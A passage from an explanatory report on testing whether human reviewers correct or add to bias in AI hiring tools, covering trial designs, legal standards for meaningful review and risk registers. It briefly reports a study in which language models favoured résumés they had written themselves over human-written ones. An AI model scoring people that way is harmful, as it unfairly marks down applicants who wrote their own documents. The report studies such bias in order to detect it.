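Recruiters treat the two candidates almost alike when the score is high, but they reject the older man much more often when it is low. A low score raises the younger man's rejection rate by 40 percentage points and the older man's by 63. The company knows that the candidates are equally qualified because it wrote the résumés, but it can never be certain of this with real applicants.

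The ICO suggests a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Planting a clearly wrong recommendation shows whether reviewers notice it, without harming a real applicant.

Reviewers who recognise an invented test case may take extra care, so the files have to look ordinary. A name chosen to suggest ethnicity may also suggest social class. The company needs to remove the test cases before it calculates its real selection rates. It is also fairer to tell staff in advance that such tests take place. With only five recruiters, the company would need many different résumés to get a reliable result, and even then it could say little about any one recruiter.

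### Why the effect changes with experience

A trial that lasts two weeks may give the wrong answer about a tool that reviewers will use for years. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. In this invented trial, the logistics company measures the gap between men's and women's invitation rates after a year:

| Recruiters' experience of the tool | Gap after a year |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 5 points |
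| Got it for the first time that day | 8 points |
| Had it all year | 12 points |
| Had it all year and lost it that day | 9 points |

The immediate effect is the 3-point difference between first-time users and people who have never had the tool. The habituation effect is the further change that comes with regular use, from 8 points to 12. Together these make up the overall effect of 7 points. The skilling effect is the lasting change in how people decide without the tool, from 5 points to 9. Wang and Baiocchi propose it mainly to find out whether people lose skills by relying on AI, but it would also detect a bias that reviewers had learned.

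Hiding the recommendation in random cases would give a misleading result here. Every recruiter would see it about half the time, so she would be partly accustomed to the tool in all her cases. If half the exposure produces half the change, the gap would be about 10 points when the recommendation is shown and 7 when it is hidden. The company would conclude that the tool added 3 points, when adopting it fully would add 7.

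Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of this error for a simple model of growing automation bias, in which reviewers make yes-or-no decisions and agree with the tool more often the more they use it. In a long trial, the estimate of how much the tool improves accuracy is too low by (1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of cases in which reviewers see the tool, μ is the share of its recommendations that are right, and β is the eventual rise in agreement due to past use. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the estimate is 6 percentage points too low. The middle term, 2μ − 1, is the difference in accuracy between agreeing with the tool and disagreeing with it, which here is 80% minus 20%, or 60 percentage points. If reviewers instead gradually stop listening to a mostly accurate tool because of its mistakes, the trial makes the tool look better than it will be.

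The proposed alternative is to randomise reviewers rather than cases. Some reviewers have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. Comparing these groups gives all four effects. If the tool helps at first but the benefit fades, the organisation can interview reviewers to find out whether they have come to trust the tool too much or to ignore it.

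Few employers have enough reviewers for the staggered design. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when there were enough reviewers. It needed at least about 175 when past use had a strong influence and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a trial with few decision-makers could give some of them the tool throughout and the others no tool, although this measures only the overall effect. Colleagues who share an office may also influence one another, in which case the organisation should randomise whole offices. The tool has to stay the same throughout the trial, which is difficult for products built on language models that suppliers update often.

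### Small numbers and combined groups

The worked example's results are uncertain even with 400 applicants, which is more than many vacancies attract. The final ratio is 0.66, but with 200 people in each group the 95% confidence interval is about 0.50 to 0.86. With 2,000 in each group, it would be about 0.61 to 0.72. The split between the tool and the reviewers is even less certain. The tool could have contributed anywhere from about 1 to 16 points and the reviewers from about 1 to 12, so the company could not tell which contributed more. If one or two recruiters made most of the decisions, the true uncertainty is greater, because their personal habits affect many cases at once.

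An employer can combine several months of decisions if the tool, the cut-off and the way reviewers work have stayed the same. It can also combine similar vacancies, but it should compare men and women within each vacancy first. Otherwise a gap may appear simply because more women applied for the most competitive jobs.

Checking one trait at a time can miss a problem that affects people with a combination of two traits. For example, a company with 100 applicants in each of four groups might invite 30 younger men, 40 older men, 40 younger women and 20 older women. Women's selection rate is 0.86 times men's, and older people's is 0.86 times younger people's, so both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule. But older women's rate is half that of younger women or older men.

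Splitting the data further soon leaves too few people in each group. Two sexes, two age bands and five ethnic groups make 20 combinations, so a company with 400 applicants would have an average of 20 in each. Testing every combination also creates false alarms, because at the usual 5% significance level, 20 tests will produce about one on average even if there is no bias. The company should therefore choose the combinations that matter most before it looks at the results, perhaps from past complaints, and treat a surprising result in any other combination as a reason to collect more data.

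### Working without data on protected traits

Many organisations do not know their applicants' ethnicity, disability or even sex, and some, such as Jobindex, stopped asking to prevent discrimination. Kaya and Bogers inferred the gender of people in Jobindex's data from their first names. They used about 600,000 records that linked a first name to a stated gender, and gave each remaining person the gender most common for their name.

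In tests on people whose gender was known, the method could classify 94.5% and was almost always right about them. It did less well on CVs that did not state a gender, leaving close to two-fifths of them unclassified, or about 23% of all CVs in the database. The method cannot classify anyone who leaves the name blank or whose name is missing from the records. A test on people who answered a question may therefore overstate how well a method will work for those who did not.

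Mistakes in assigning people to groups usually make the gap between the groups look smaller. In the worked example, if 10% of the people assigned to each group really belonged to the other, the ratio would appear to be 0.72 instead of 0.66. Names are a weaker guide to ethnicity than to sex in many countries, and no guide to most disabilities. They are still useful for studying reviewers, who may also be guessing from the name. If the recruiter discriminates against candidates whose names sound foreign, the impression the name gives matters more than the candidate's actual background.

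Asking applicants directly is usually more accurate, as long as answering is voluntary and the recruiter cannot see the answers. Applicants who decline may differ from those who answer, so the company should report how many declined at each stage of the process.

EU data protection law tightly limits the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended that permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

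The permission is for exceptional use, and a deployer has to meet every one of these conditions:

- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
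- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for the extension to stay narrow and strictly necessary. The new rule does not require deployers to look for bias. It is also somewhat unclear whether the rule covers a study of reviewers alone. According to the preamble, bias can result from what deployers do, which supports including reviewers' decisions, but the article itself is about AI systems and models.

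The ban on access by other parties appears to stop the logistics company from sending applicants' ethnicity to the software developer or an outside auditor. The company could instead calculate the recommendation, acceptance and rescue rates for each group and send only those, as long as no group is so small that the figures identify someone. It can also keep the rates after deleting the ethnicity data, to compare results from year to year.

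## Designing a review that can correct bias

An organisation that measures its reviewers' effect may find that they leave the tool's bias in place or add to it. Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to fix this, because much of what they do depends on how managers have set up the review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Managers have to decide who reviews, which cases reviewers see, what information they get and when, how long they have, what reasons they must give, and what happens when they disagree with the tool.

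### Who reviews

Experienced staff are not always the most careful reviewers. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality tool. The experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality tool, apparently because they stopped paying attention when the tool was good.

An employer can choose reviewers by testing them. In the US bail research, about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm by overriding it, and job titles would not have distinguished those judges from the others. The logistics company could give all its recruiters the same test résumés, some with a plainly wrong score, and choose the people who correct the wrong scores and leave the right ones unchanged. Each recruiter would need to review dozens of résumés, because someone who catches seven errors out of ten may just have been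 luckier than someone who catches five.

Training is often recommended, but little evidence supports it. Baldini, in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, an outline of a doctoral thesis on EU law, finds wide agreement on bias training and on clear rules for when to intervene, but describes their benefits as only "hypothesized". Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The Washington experiment's result on implicit association tests is too uncertain to justify buying a course. Teaching recruiters the particular tool's weaknesses may help more. A recruiter who knows that the software underrates shop managers knows which résumés to reread, but an employer would still have to test whether she does.

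### Which cases to review

Reviewing every case gives the most protection but takes the most work. Reviewing only the tool's rejections takes less work and can reverse the rejection of people the tool underrates, but people it overrates keep their advantage.

Many organisations send reviewers only the cases close to the cut-off, where a small scoring error could change the result. This misses large errors. If the logistics company's software takes 20 points off women who came through shop management, many of them will score too low to reach a reviewer.

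A recruiter who reviews only the rejections near the cut-off can miss strong candidates whom the software scored much lower. Adding a random sample of the other rejections can reveal these errors with modest extra work. The software rejects 132 of the 300 applicants, and reading all 132 résumés at seven minutes each would take more than 15 hours. If 40 of them are within five points of the cut-off, the recruiter could read those and a random 20 of the other 92 in seven hours. If she finds several strong candidates among the 20, the company will know that it has to read the rest and fix the tool.

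### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who records her judgement of a candidate before seeing the score cannot anchor that judgement on the score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their judgement. Incorrect advice harmed their judgements more when they received it beforehand.

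The drawback of judging first is that people seldom change an answer they have already given, even when the tool is right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judging first is therefore most useful when the tool is more biased than the reviewer. It also takes longer, and it does not stop people from gradually learning a tool's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

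Recording a first judgement also makes the tool's influence easier to measure, which is why *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in an experiment where workers classified images. The logistics company could compare recruiters' first and final decisions for each group. If recruiters drop 10% of the men they first meant to invite and 25% of the women, the scores are causing women to lose invitations at a higher rate than men.

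Hiding names, photographs and other signs of a protected trait stops a reviewer from using them directly. But at Jobindex, recruiters who could not see candidates' gender still favoured men in most job categories, perhaps because work histories differ. Hiding a trait only from the tool does not prevent bias either, because reviewers can still act on it, as German participants did with nationality in the European experiment.

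Hiding traits can also backfire. In a French randomised trial, the public employment service removed personal details from some of the résumés it sent to employers. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found that firms were less likely to interview minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous. The firms had volunteered, and some may previously have made allowances for weaker résumés from minority candidates, which anonymity prevented.

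Warnings have had mixed results. They reduced copying in the experiments with coloured cells, but the European professionals followed the tool they had been warned about as often as the other one. *Barriers to AI Adoption* gave workers more specific information to stop them from losing trust in the AI after a single mistake. It told them that the AI was right 85% of the time and might do well on images people find hard but miss ones that look easy. An employer could give similar details about the groups or careers its tool judges badly, then use test cases to see whether reviewers correct more errors.

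### Showing reviewers the tool's bias

Reviewers might resist a biased tool if they could see its bias as they made each decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested this with 48 non-experts in the United States (12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women), who decided whether to grant parole. Each profile gave the candidate's criminal record, age, sex, ethnicity and photograph. The researchers altered real records from Broward County, Florida, so that every demographic group of candidates had the same criminal histories and the same rate of reoffending.

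Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the tool's ethnic bias. The chart showed how strong the bias was, which group it disadvantaged, and how much each piece of information contributed to it.

| | Alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
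| Average accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap in accuracy between men and women | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected by chance from an unbiased person | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

The researchers concluded that the charts made people significantly fairer than they were alone, with some loss in ease of use. But the smaller gaps in accuracy between groups could be due to the larger number of decisions. The researchers measured each person's gap without regard to its direction, so random mistakes also counted as bias. If someone judges four Black and four white candidates, one more mistake in one group than in the other creates a gap of 25 percentage points, compared with about 6 points if they judge 16 candidates in each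 group.

The "chance" row shows the average gap for a person who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's group. The observed gaps are no larger. The researchers say a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests the effect was large enough to explain the result.

They also found that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. The 45% is puzzling because half of the candidates reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. But the 45% averages each person's rate, so people who denied parole to very few candidates may have pulled it down.

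Even without these problems, the study would not show that people can correct a biased tool, because its tool was not biased. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that the tool was right half the time for every group. They generated the charts at random, half showing high bias and half low. Participants agreed with the tool in 59% of cases without the charts and 57% with them, not a significant difference. When tested on the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. A better test would use a tool with a known bias and the same number of decisions in each condition, and count how many of the tool's mistakes people corrected.

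In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) gave 600 people biased recommendations from a tool. The participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The tool was wrong about six of them, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third also saw highlighting on words that tend to reveal gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

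Neither type of explanation made people more accurate. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the tool when they saw gendered words than job-related ones. They had noticed that the tool was using gender, but this did not help them work out which recommendations were wrong. They classified more women as professors, including women who were teachers.

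These overrides still made the errors more equal. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male ones. Gendered explanations cut that gap to 9.7 points, partly because people mistook more male professors for teachers. An organisation that looked only at the gap would conclude that its reviewers had learned to spot bias. To check this, it would need to count correct and incorrect overrides separately.

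Job-related words had the opposite effect. People thought the tool was fairer, although its recommendations were just as biased, and the gaps between men and women grew. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by designing explanations that hide a tool's use of sensitive information.

Explanations may be more useful if reviewers can check them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the tool's answer. If the résumé software reports "no supervisory experience found", the recruiter can check the résumé in seconds, but she can't use the résumé to check a report that work history lowered the score by 12 points.

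### Time, reasons and consequences

An employer can find out how long a careful review takes by timing recruiters who reach sound decisions on test résumés without seeing a score. If each résumé takes seven minutes, a recruiter can review 60 in a seven-hour day. A manager who assigns 168 has in effect chosen to let the score determine most of the decisions. An average time per file is better than a fixed limit because it lets the recruiter spend longer on an unusual career.

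If reviewers must explain overrides but not acceptances, agreeing takes less effort. But letting them override without a reason also has risks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made exceptions to hiring test results more often tended to get worse hires. *Man and machine* notes that race helped predict when Virginia judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

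A more even-handed rule would require reviewers to write a short reason for every rejection, citing something in the application, whether or not the tool agreed. At a minute each, the reasons for 100 rejections would take less than two hours to write. This suggestion needs testing. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. Reasons can also become a formality, as they could in Kentucky's bail courts.

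Reviewers also need to know how their manager will treat an override that turns out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes judging reliance on a tool by the outcome from judging it by whether it was a good strategy. Suppose the tool is right in 80% of routine cases and the recruiter in 70%. Following the tool in those cases is a good strategy, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Overriding it because the résumé shows six years' relevant experience may also be reasonable, even if the new supervisor leaves after a month. A manager who investigates only failed overrides teaches recruiters to copy the tool. Checking a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the tool, avoids this.

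Setting a minimum number of overrides would force reviewers to reject good advice to reach it. Green argues that if an organisation does not trust a tool without frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

### A second reader or a second model

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 suitable women and the first recruiter reverses 50 of those rejections. An equally good second recruiter whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would reverse 25 of the remaining 50. If she shares her colleague's prejudice and reverses only five, 45 suitable women remain rejected despite the company paying for a second review.

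The second recruiter may also defer to her colleague. Kaya and Bogers describe a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, so a colleague's verdict could sway her more than the score does. The parole study cites research showing that groups can reduce social bias and make more accurate decisions, but that close-knit groups may put agreement ahead of accuracy. The second recruiter should therefore decide before she sees the first one's verdict. The company can limit the cost by assigning a second recruiter to only a random sample of cases.

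A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer, but it may share the first model's faults. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people or other models, even when the content was equally good. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major commercial and open-source models. If two such models screen applicants, both may mark down someone who wrote her own résumé, and their agreement will make the low score look correct. Newer models may behave differently, so an employer should test the pair on résumés with known scoring errors and count how many of the first model's mistakes the second one detects.

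### What the law counts as adequate review

The most detailed definition comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in 2026. "Meaningful human review" there means review by someone with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
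- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The law lets people request such a review only after an adverse outcome, and the deployer must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify these rights. The law also excludes tools that staff use only to summarise or organise information for human review, so it may not cover a summary that omits a decisive fact.

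In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The EU has postponed these requirements for hiring tools. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for giving little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight, and for ignoring evidence that explanations can make people trust a faulty system more.

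The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities have said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a "token gesture" is not enough.

The EU Court of Justice extended this protection in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, but lenders formally decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule therefore still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but almost always follows the score. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants if employers routinely reject everyone with a low score.

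In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act does not list conditions like Colorado's. California's privacy regulations are more specific, and count a person's involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions must comply with the regulations' rules on those tools from 1 January 2027, unless human involvement meets this standard. Green warns that rules of this kind can encourage organisations to add a superficial reviewer to avoid regulation.

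An organisation can test most of these conditions directly, and Colorado's list is a convenient starting point:

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Authority | Follow overrides to the final decision and count how many a manager reverses |
| Primary evidence | Put a decisive fact in the original file but not the summary, and see whether reviewers act on it |
| Training | Train a random half of the reviewers first, then compare both halves on the same test cases |
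| No defaulting to the output | Hide the recommendation in random cases, and plant some clearly wrong ones |
| Enough information | Ask reviewers what the score predicts, where it fails and what drove it in a given case |

A process could pass all five tests without making decisions fairer, because a well-trained reviewer with full authority who reads everything may still be prejudiced. The organisation therefore also has to measure her effect on selection rates and errors for each group.

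### Whether to require review that may not help

Green argues that governments should rely on human review only where there is evidence that it works. He examines 41 policies on government algorithms, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. He finds that most evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice, and explanations do not reliably help.

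He also argues that requiring review can do harm, because it makes flawed tools seem safe and shifts blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

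Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, then show that its staff can oversee it. The agency would test this oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green would have people decide without the tool if it is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of individual judgement. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for randomised trials of human oversight. If reviewers could not prevent a system's bias, the organisation could not use it in that form.

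These proposals fit the evidence better than a general rule that a person must be involved. Some results are more encouraging than Green's account, such as the US child-protection trial in which access to a score reduced injuries and narrowed disparities. But success in one setting does not show that review will work in another, so there is reason to demand local evidence. Small employers would find this difficult because they make too few decisions to run a convincing trial. Developers could test the review process with recruiters from several customers, though each employer would still need to check that its own staff had similar time and authority.

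The main reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of review. Corrêa and colleagues identify two others, accountability and empathy. A person, unlike a machine, can answer for a decision. Empathy also lets a reviewer take account of circumstances that the system ignores. For example, a manager may understand why a bereaved employee has missed deadlines, when software would only flag poor performance. People may also find it undignified to be judged by a machine alone, even if its judgement is accurate.

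In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) found some support for this view. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. Having a person make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% (28.5 points).

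Applicants were 16 points more likely to choose a description that included the right to have a person review a rejection. The effect was about the same whether the system made few mistakes or many. If applicants valued this right only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues could not draw the same conclusion about having a person make the original decision, because its value did not stay within the limits they had set in advance. Applicants were choosing between descriptions and did not know how well any review would work.

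Applicants' preference for dealing with a person is a good reason to offer them that contact, but it is not evidence that the person will treat them fairly. A reviewer also provides little accountability if she has no time to read the file and takes the blame for a tool she did not choose. Out of respect, the logistics company could let every applicant explain their circumstances to a recruiter, even without proof that this reduces bias. But if its software recommends women at 0.70 times the rate of men, the company should not cite that recruiter as a safeguard until a trial shows that her decisions narrow the gap without rejecting a larger number of suitable applicants.

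## Managing fairness as an organisational risk

A test of whether human review makes decisions fairer soon goes out of date. If the developer updates the software or a manager shortens the deadline, a review that narrowed the gap between men and women may widen it a few months later. An organisation can guard against this by managing unfair decisions as a risk, much as it does fire or fraud, and giving someone the job of monitoring them and the power to stop them.

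### Owners, limits and the power to switch off

The owner of a risk is the person who must answer for it. At the logistics company, that should be the head of recruitment, who sets the cut-off score and can overrule a deadline. The recruiter controls neither, so making her the owner would give the company someone to blame without reducing the risk.

The owner needs a tolerance, a measurable limit beyond which the company has to act. "We do not accept discrimination" cannot serve as one, because no figure would show that the company had crossed it. Senior managers should set the limit before they see any results, or they may pick one that the current process already meets.

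Before the tool goes into use, the company maps the process and tests how recruiters respond to the scores. Once the tool is in use, the company monitors their decisions, and when a figure crosses the limit, it reports the problem to someone with more authority by a fixed date. The report should go beyond the head of recruitment, who may have chosen the software and have reason to explain away a bad figure.

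Someone must also be able to switch the tool off. Without scores, recruiters would have to read all 300 résumés for each vacancy, which takes 35 hours at seven minutes each. If the company cut its recruitment staff when it bought the software, it no longer has enough people to do that reading and cannot in practice switch the tool off. Recruiters may also be more biased than the tool, so switching it off is not always fairer. The company should therefore keep hiding the score in a random sample of cases.

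### What the main frameworks ask for

The best-known US guide is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers the whole organisation, including its policies and lines of responsibility. In the other three, an organisation works out where a particular system could do harm, measures that harm, and decides what to do about it. One of the framework's aims is for systems to be "fair with their harmful biases managed", but each organisation has to choose its own limits.

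NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how much of the material on bias will survive. An employer that cites the framework in its policies should specify which version it means.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The certificate covers the management system, not the outcomes of hiring decisions, so a company could hold one while its recruiters invite women to interview at 0.70 times the rate of men.

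The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes the "three lines" model, which sets out who checks whom. The people who run a process manage its risks day to day, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. At the logistics company, the head of recruitment would run the review, a compliance officer would calculate the ratios, and an internal auditor would reopen some files to check the officer's figures. A small firm may have to hire an outside auditor.

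US banks have long had more detailed guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. In April 2026 the regulators replaced guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes the new guidance as not enforceable and mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and its definition of a model excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

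The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, and lists human review, internal audit and independent challenge among the areas examiners may look at. Banks do not have to set a separate limit for AI risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework does not require a bank to test whether its loan officers correct biased scores, though a bank that never does so may still break discrimination law.

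### A register entry for the résumé case

A risk register is a list of what could go wrong, what the organisation does about it and who is responsible. The draft NIST guide *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how registers for individual systems feed into a profile of the risks to the whole enterprise. Directors may see only a line or two about each risk, so a vague entry can hide a serious problem from the people with the most power to fix it.

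Suppose the logistics company fills 16 supervisor posts a year, four in each quarter, and each attracts 200 men and 100 women. A complete entry might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Suitable women lose interviews: about nine per vacancy, or 144 a year, if women are as suitable as men |
| Cause in the review | Recruiters do not correct low scores for careers in shop management. They never see résumés below the cut-off, have two and a half minutes for each of the others, and must give written reasons only for overrides |
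| Existing control | A recruiter reads each résumé that the software passes. Status: untested |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Measure 1 | Women's invitation rate divided by men's, over the quarter's four vacancies |
| Threshold and action | Below 0.80: the compliance officer tells the managing director within 5 working days of the quarter's end. Within 15, the head of recruitment has another recruiter reread 200 of the 876 rejected résumés, chosen at random, without scores |
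| Measure 2 | Invitations for 40 planted résumés per quarter that show strong experience but have scores just above the cut-off |
| Threshold and action | Fewer than 28: within 10 working days, the head of recruitment allows seven minutes per résumé and requires reasons for all rejections |
| Stop rule | Measure 1 below 0.80 for two quarters running: the compliance officer switches off the scores within one working day, unless the hidden-score cases show that recruiters do worse without them. Only the managing director can restore them |
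| Next full assessment | In 12 months, or before any change to the software, cut-off or deadline |

The 0.80 comes from the four-fifths rule, and the company could choose a stricter figure. Choosing how many decisions to combine is harder. If men and women had the same 27% chance of an invitation, a single vacancy would still produce a ratio below 0.80 about 14% of the time, so checking each vacancy separately would cause about two false alarms a year. A quarterly check that combines four vacancies cuts the chance to under 2%, or about one false alarm in 15 years. At the company's present rates of 30% and 21%, the quarterly ratio would fall below 0.80 about 89% of the time.

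These figures assume that men and women are equally suitable and that each decision is independent. If 30% of the men and 25% of the women were suitable, a recruiter who made no mistakes would still average a ratio of 0.83 and set off the alarm in about a third of quarters. The alarm is a reason to reread résumés, which shows whether recruiters turned away suitable people. The rereading covers both sexes because reopening only the women's files would itself treat applicants differently by sex.

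The threshold for planted résumés, 28 invitations out of 40, is based on a trial in which the company's recruiters invited 80% of such candidates without seeing a score. Recruiters who still invited 80% would fall below the threshold by chance in about 4% of quarters, or once in six years. If the scores had lowered their invitation rate to 60%, the test would detect the drop about 87% of the time.

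The stop rule needs two bad quarters in a row, so it almost never fires by accident when men and women have equal chances. But women could lose 72 interviews over those two quarters, and most of the jobs will have gone to other people before anyone acts. The company should offer applicants it wrongly rejected an interview for the next vacancy. It could also stop sooner and accept more false alarms, which take up recruiters' time but do not deprive applicants of jobs.

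### How risk management can keep bias in place

Organisations usually lower a risk's rating when they have a control for it. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 applicants and the company assumes in its risk register that human reviewers reverse 90 of those rejections. If recruiters reverse only 20, the company believes it has ten wrongful rejections when it has 80. The low rating then gives it a reason not to look more closely. The OCC framework creates some risk of this error because it allows banks to classify a use of AI partly by the degree of human oversight. A lending tool might escape stricter controls because an officer signs every decision, even if the officer almost never disagrees with the tool. Marking the control "untested" in the register prevents the company from lowering the rating before it has evidence that the control works.

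A single assessment can mislead in the same way. Amsterdam's welfare model showed a new bias when it was used on live applications, and a process can change after a successful test. The register therefore ties the next assessment to changes in the process as well as to a date.

Assessors may also have reasons to be lenient. A compliance officer whose pay and promotion depend on the head of recruitment will find it hard to report that the review has failed. Hiring an outsider does not remove the problem if the company chooses and pays that outsider. In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of New York audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even where the demographic data of most applicants were missing. They found no published audit by that auditor with a failing result, though this could be because employers did not publish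 the failures.

Counting harm as a cost to the firm can make a fair process look wasteful. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin announcing the draft guide, proposes describing risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them. Suppose the logistics company estimates a 2% yearly chance of a discrimination claim costing $200,000, an expected cost of $4,000 a year. Giving recruiters seven minutes per résumé would take about 200 more hours a year, or $8,000 at $40 an hour. On those figures the company would keep the short deadline. The calculation leaves out the 144 interviews that women lose, and it makes the risk look smaller when rejected applicants are less likely to sue. A firm that counts harm this way also has a motive to use its lawyers to keep test results confidential. The register entry therefore puts lost interviews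 first.

Review depends on people being willing to disagree with the software, and some targets discourage this. A manager might read a low override rate as proof that the software works and set a limit of 5%. A recruiter who sees 168 résumés can then override at most eight recommendations. If the software is wrong about 20 of the 168 candidates, at least 12 errors will remain, however good she is. The planted résumés avoid this problem.

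### New York City's trial of compulsory audits

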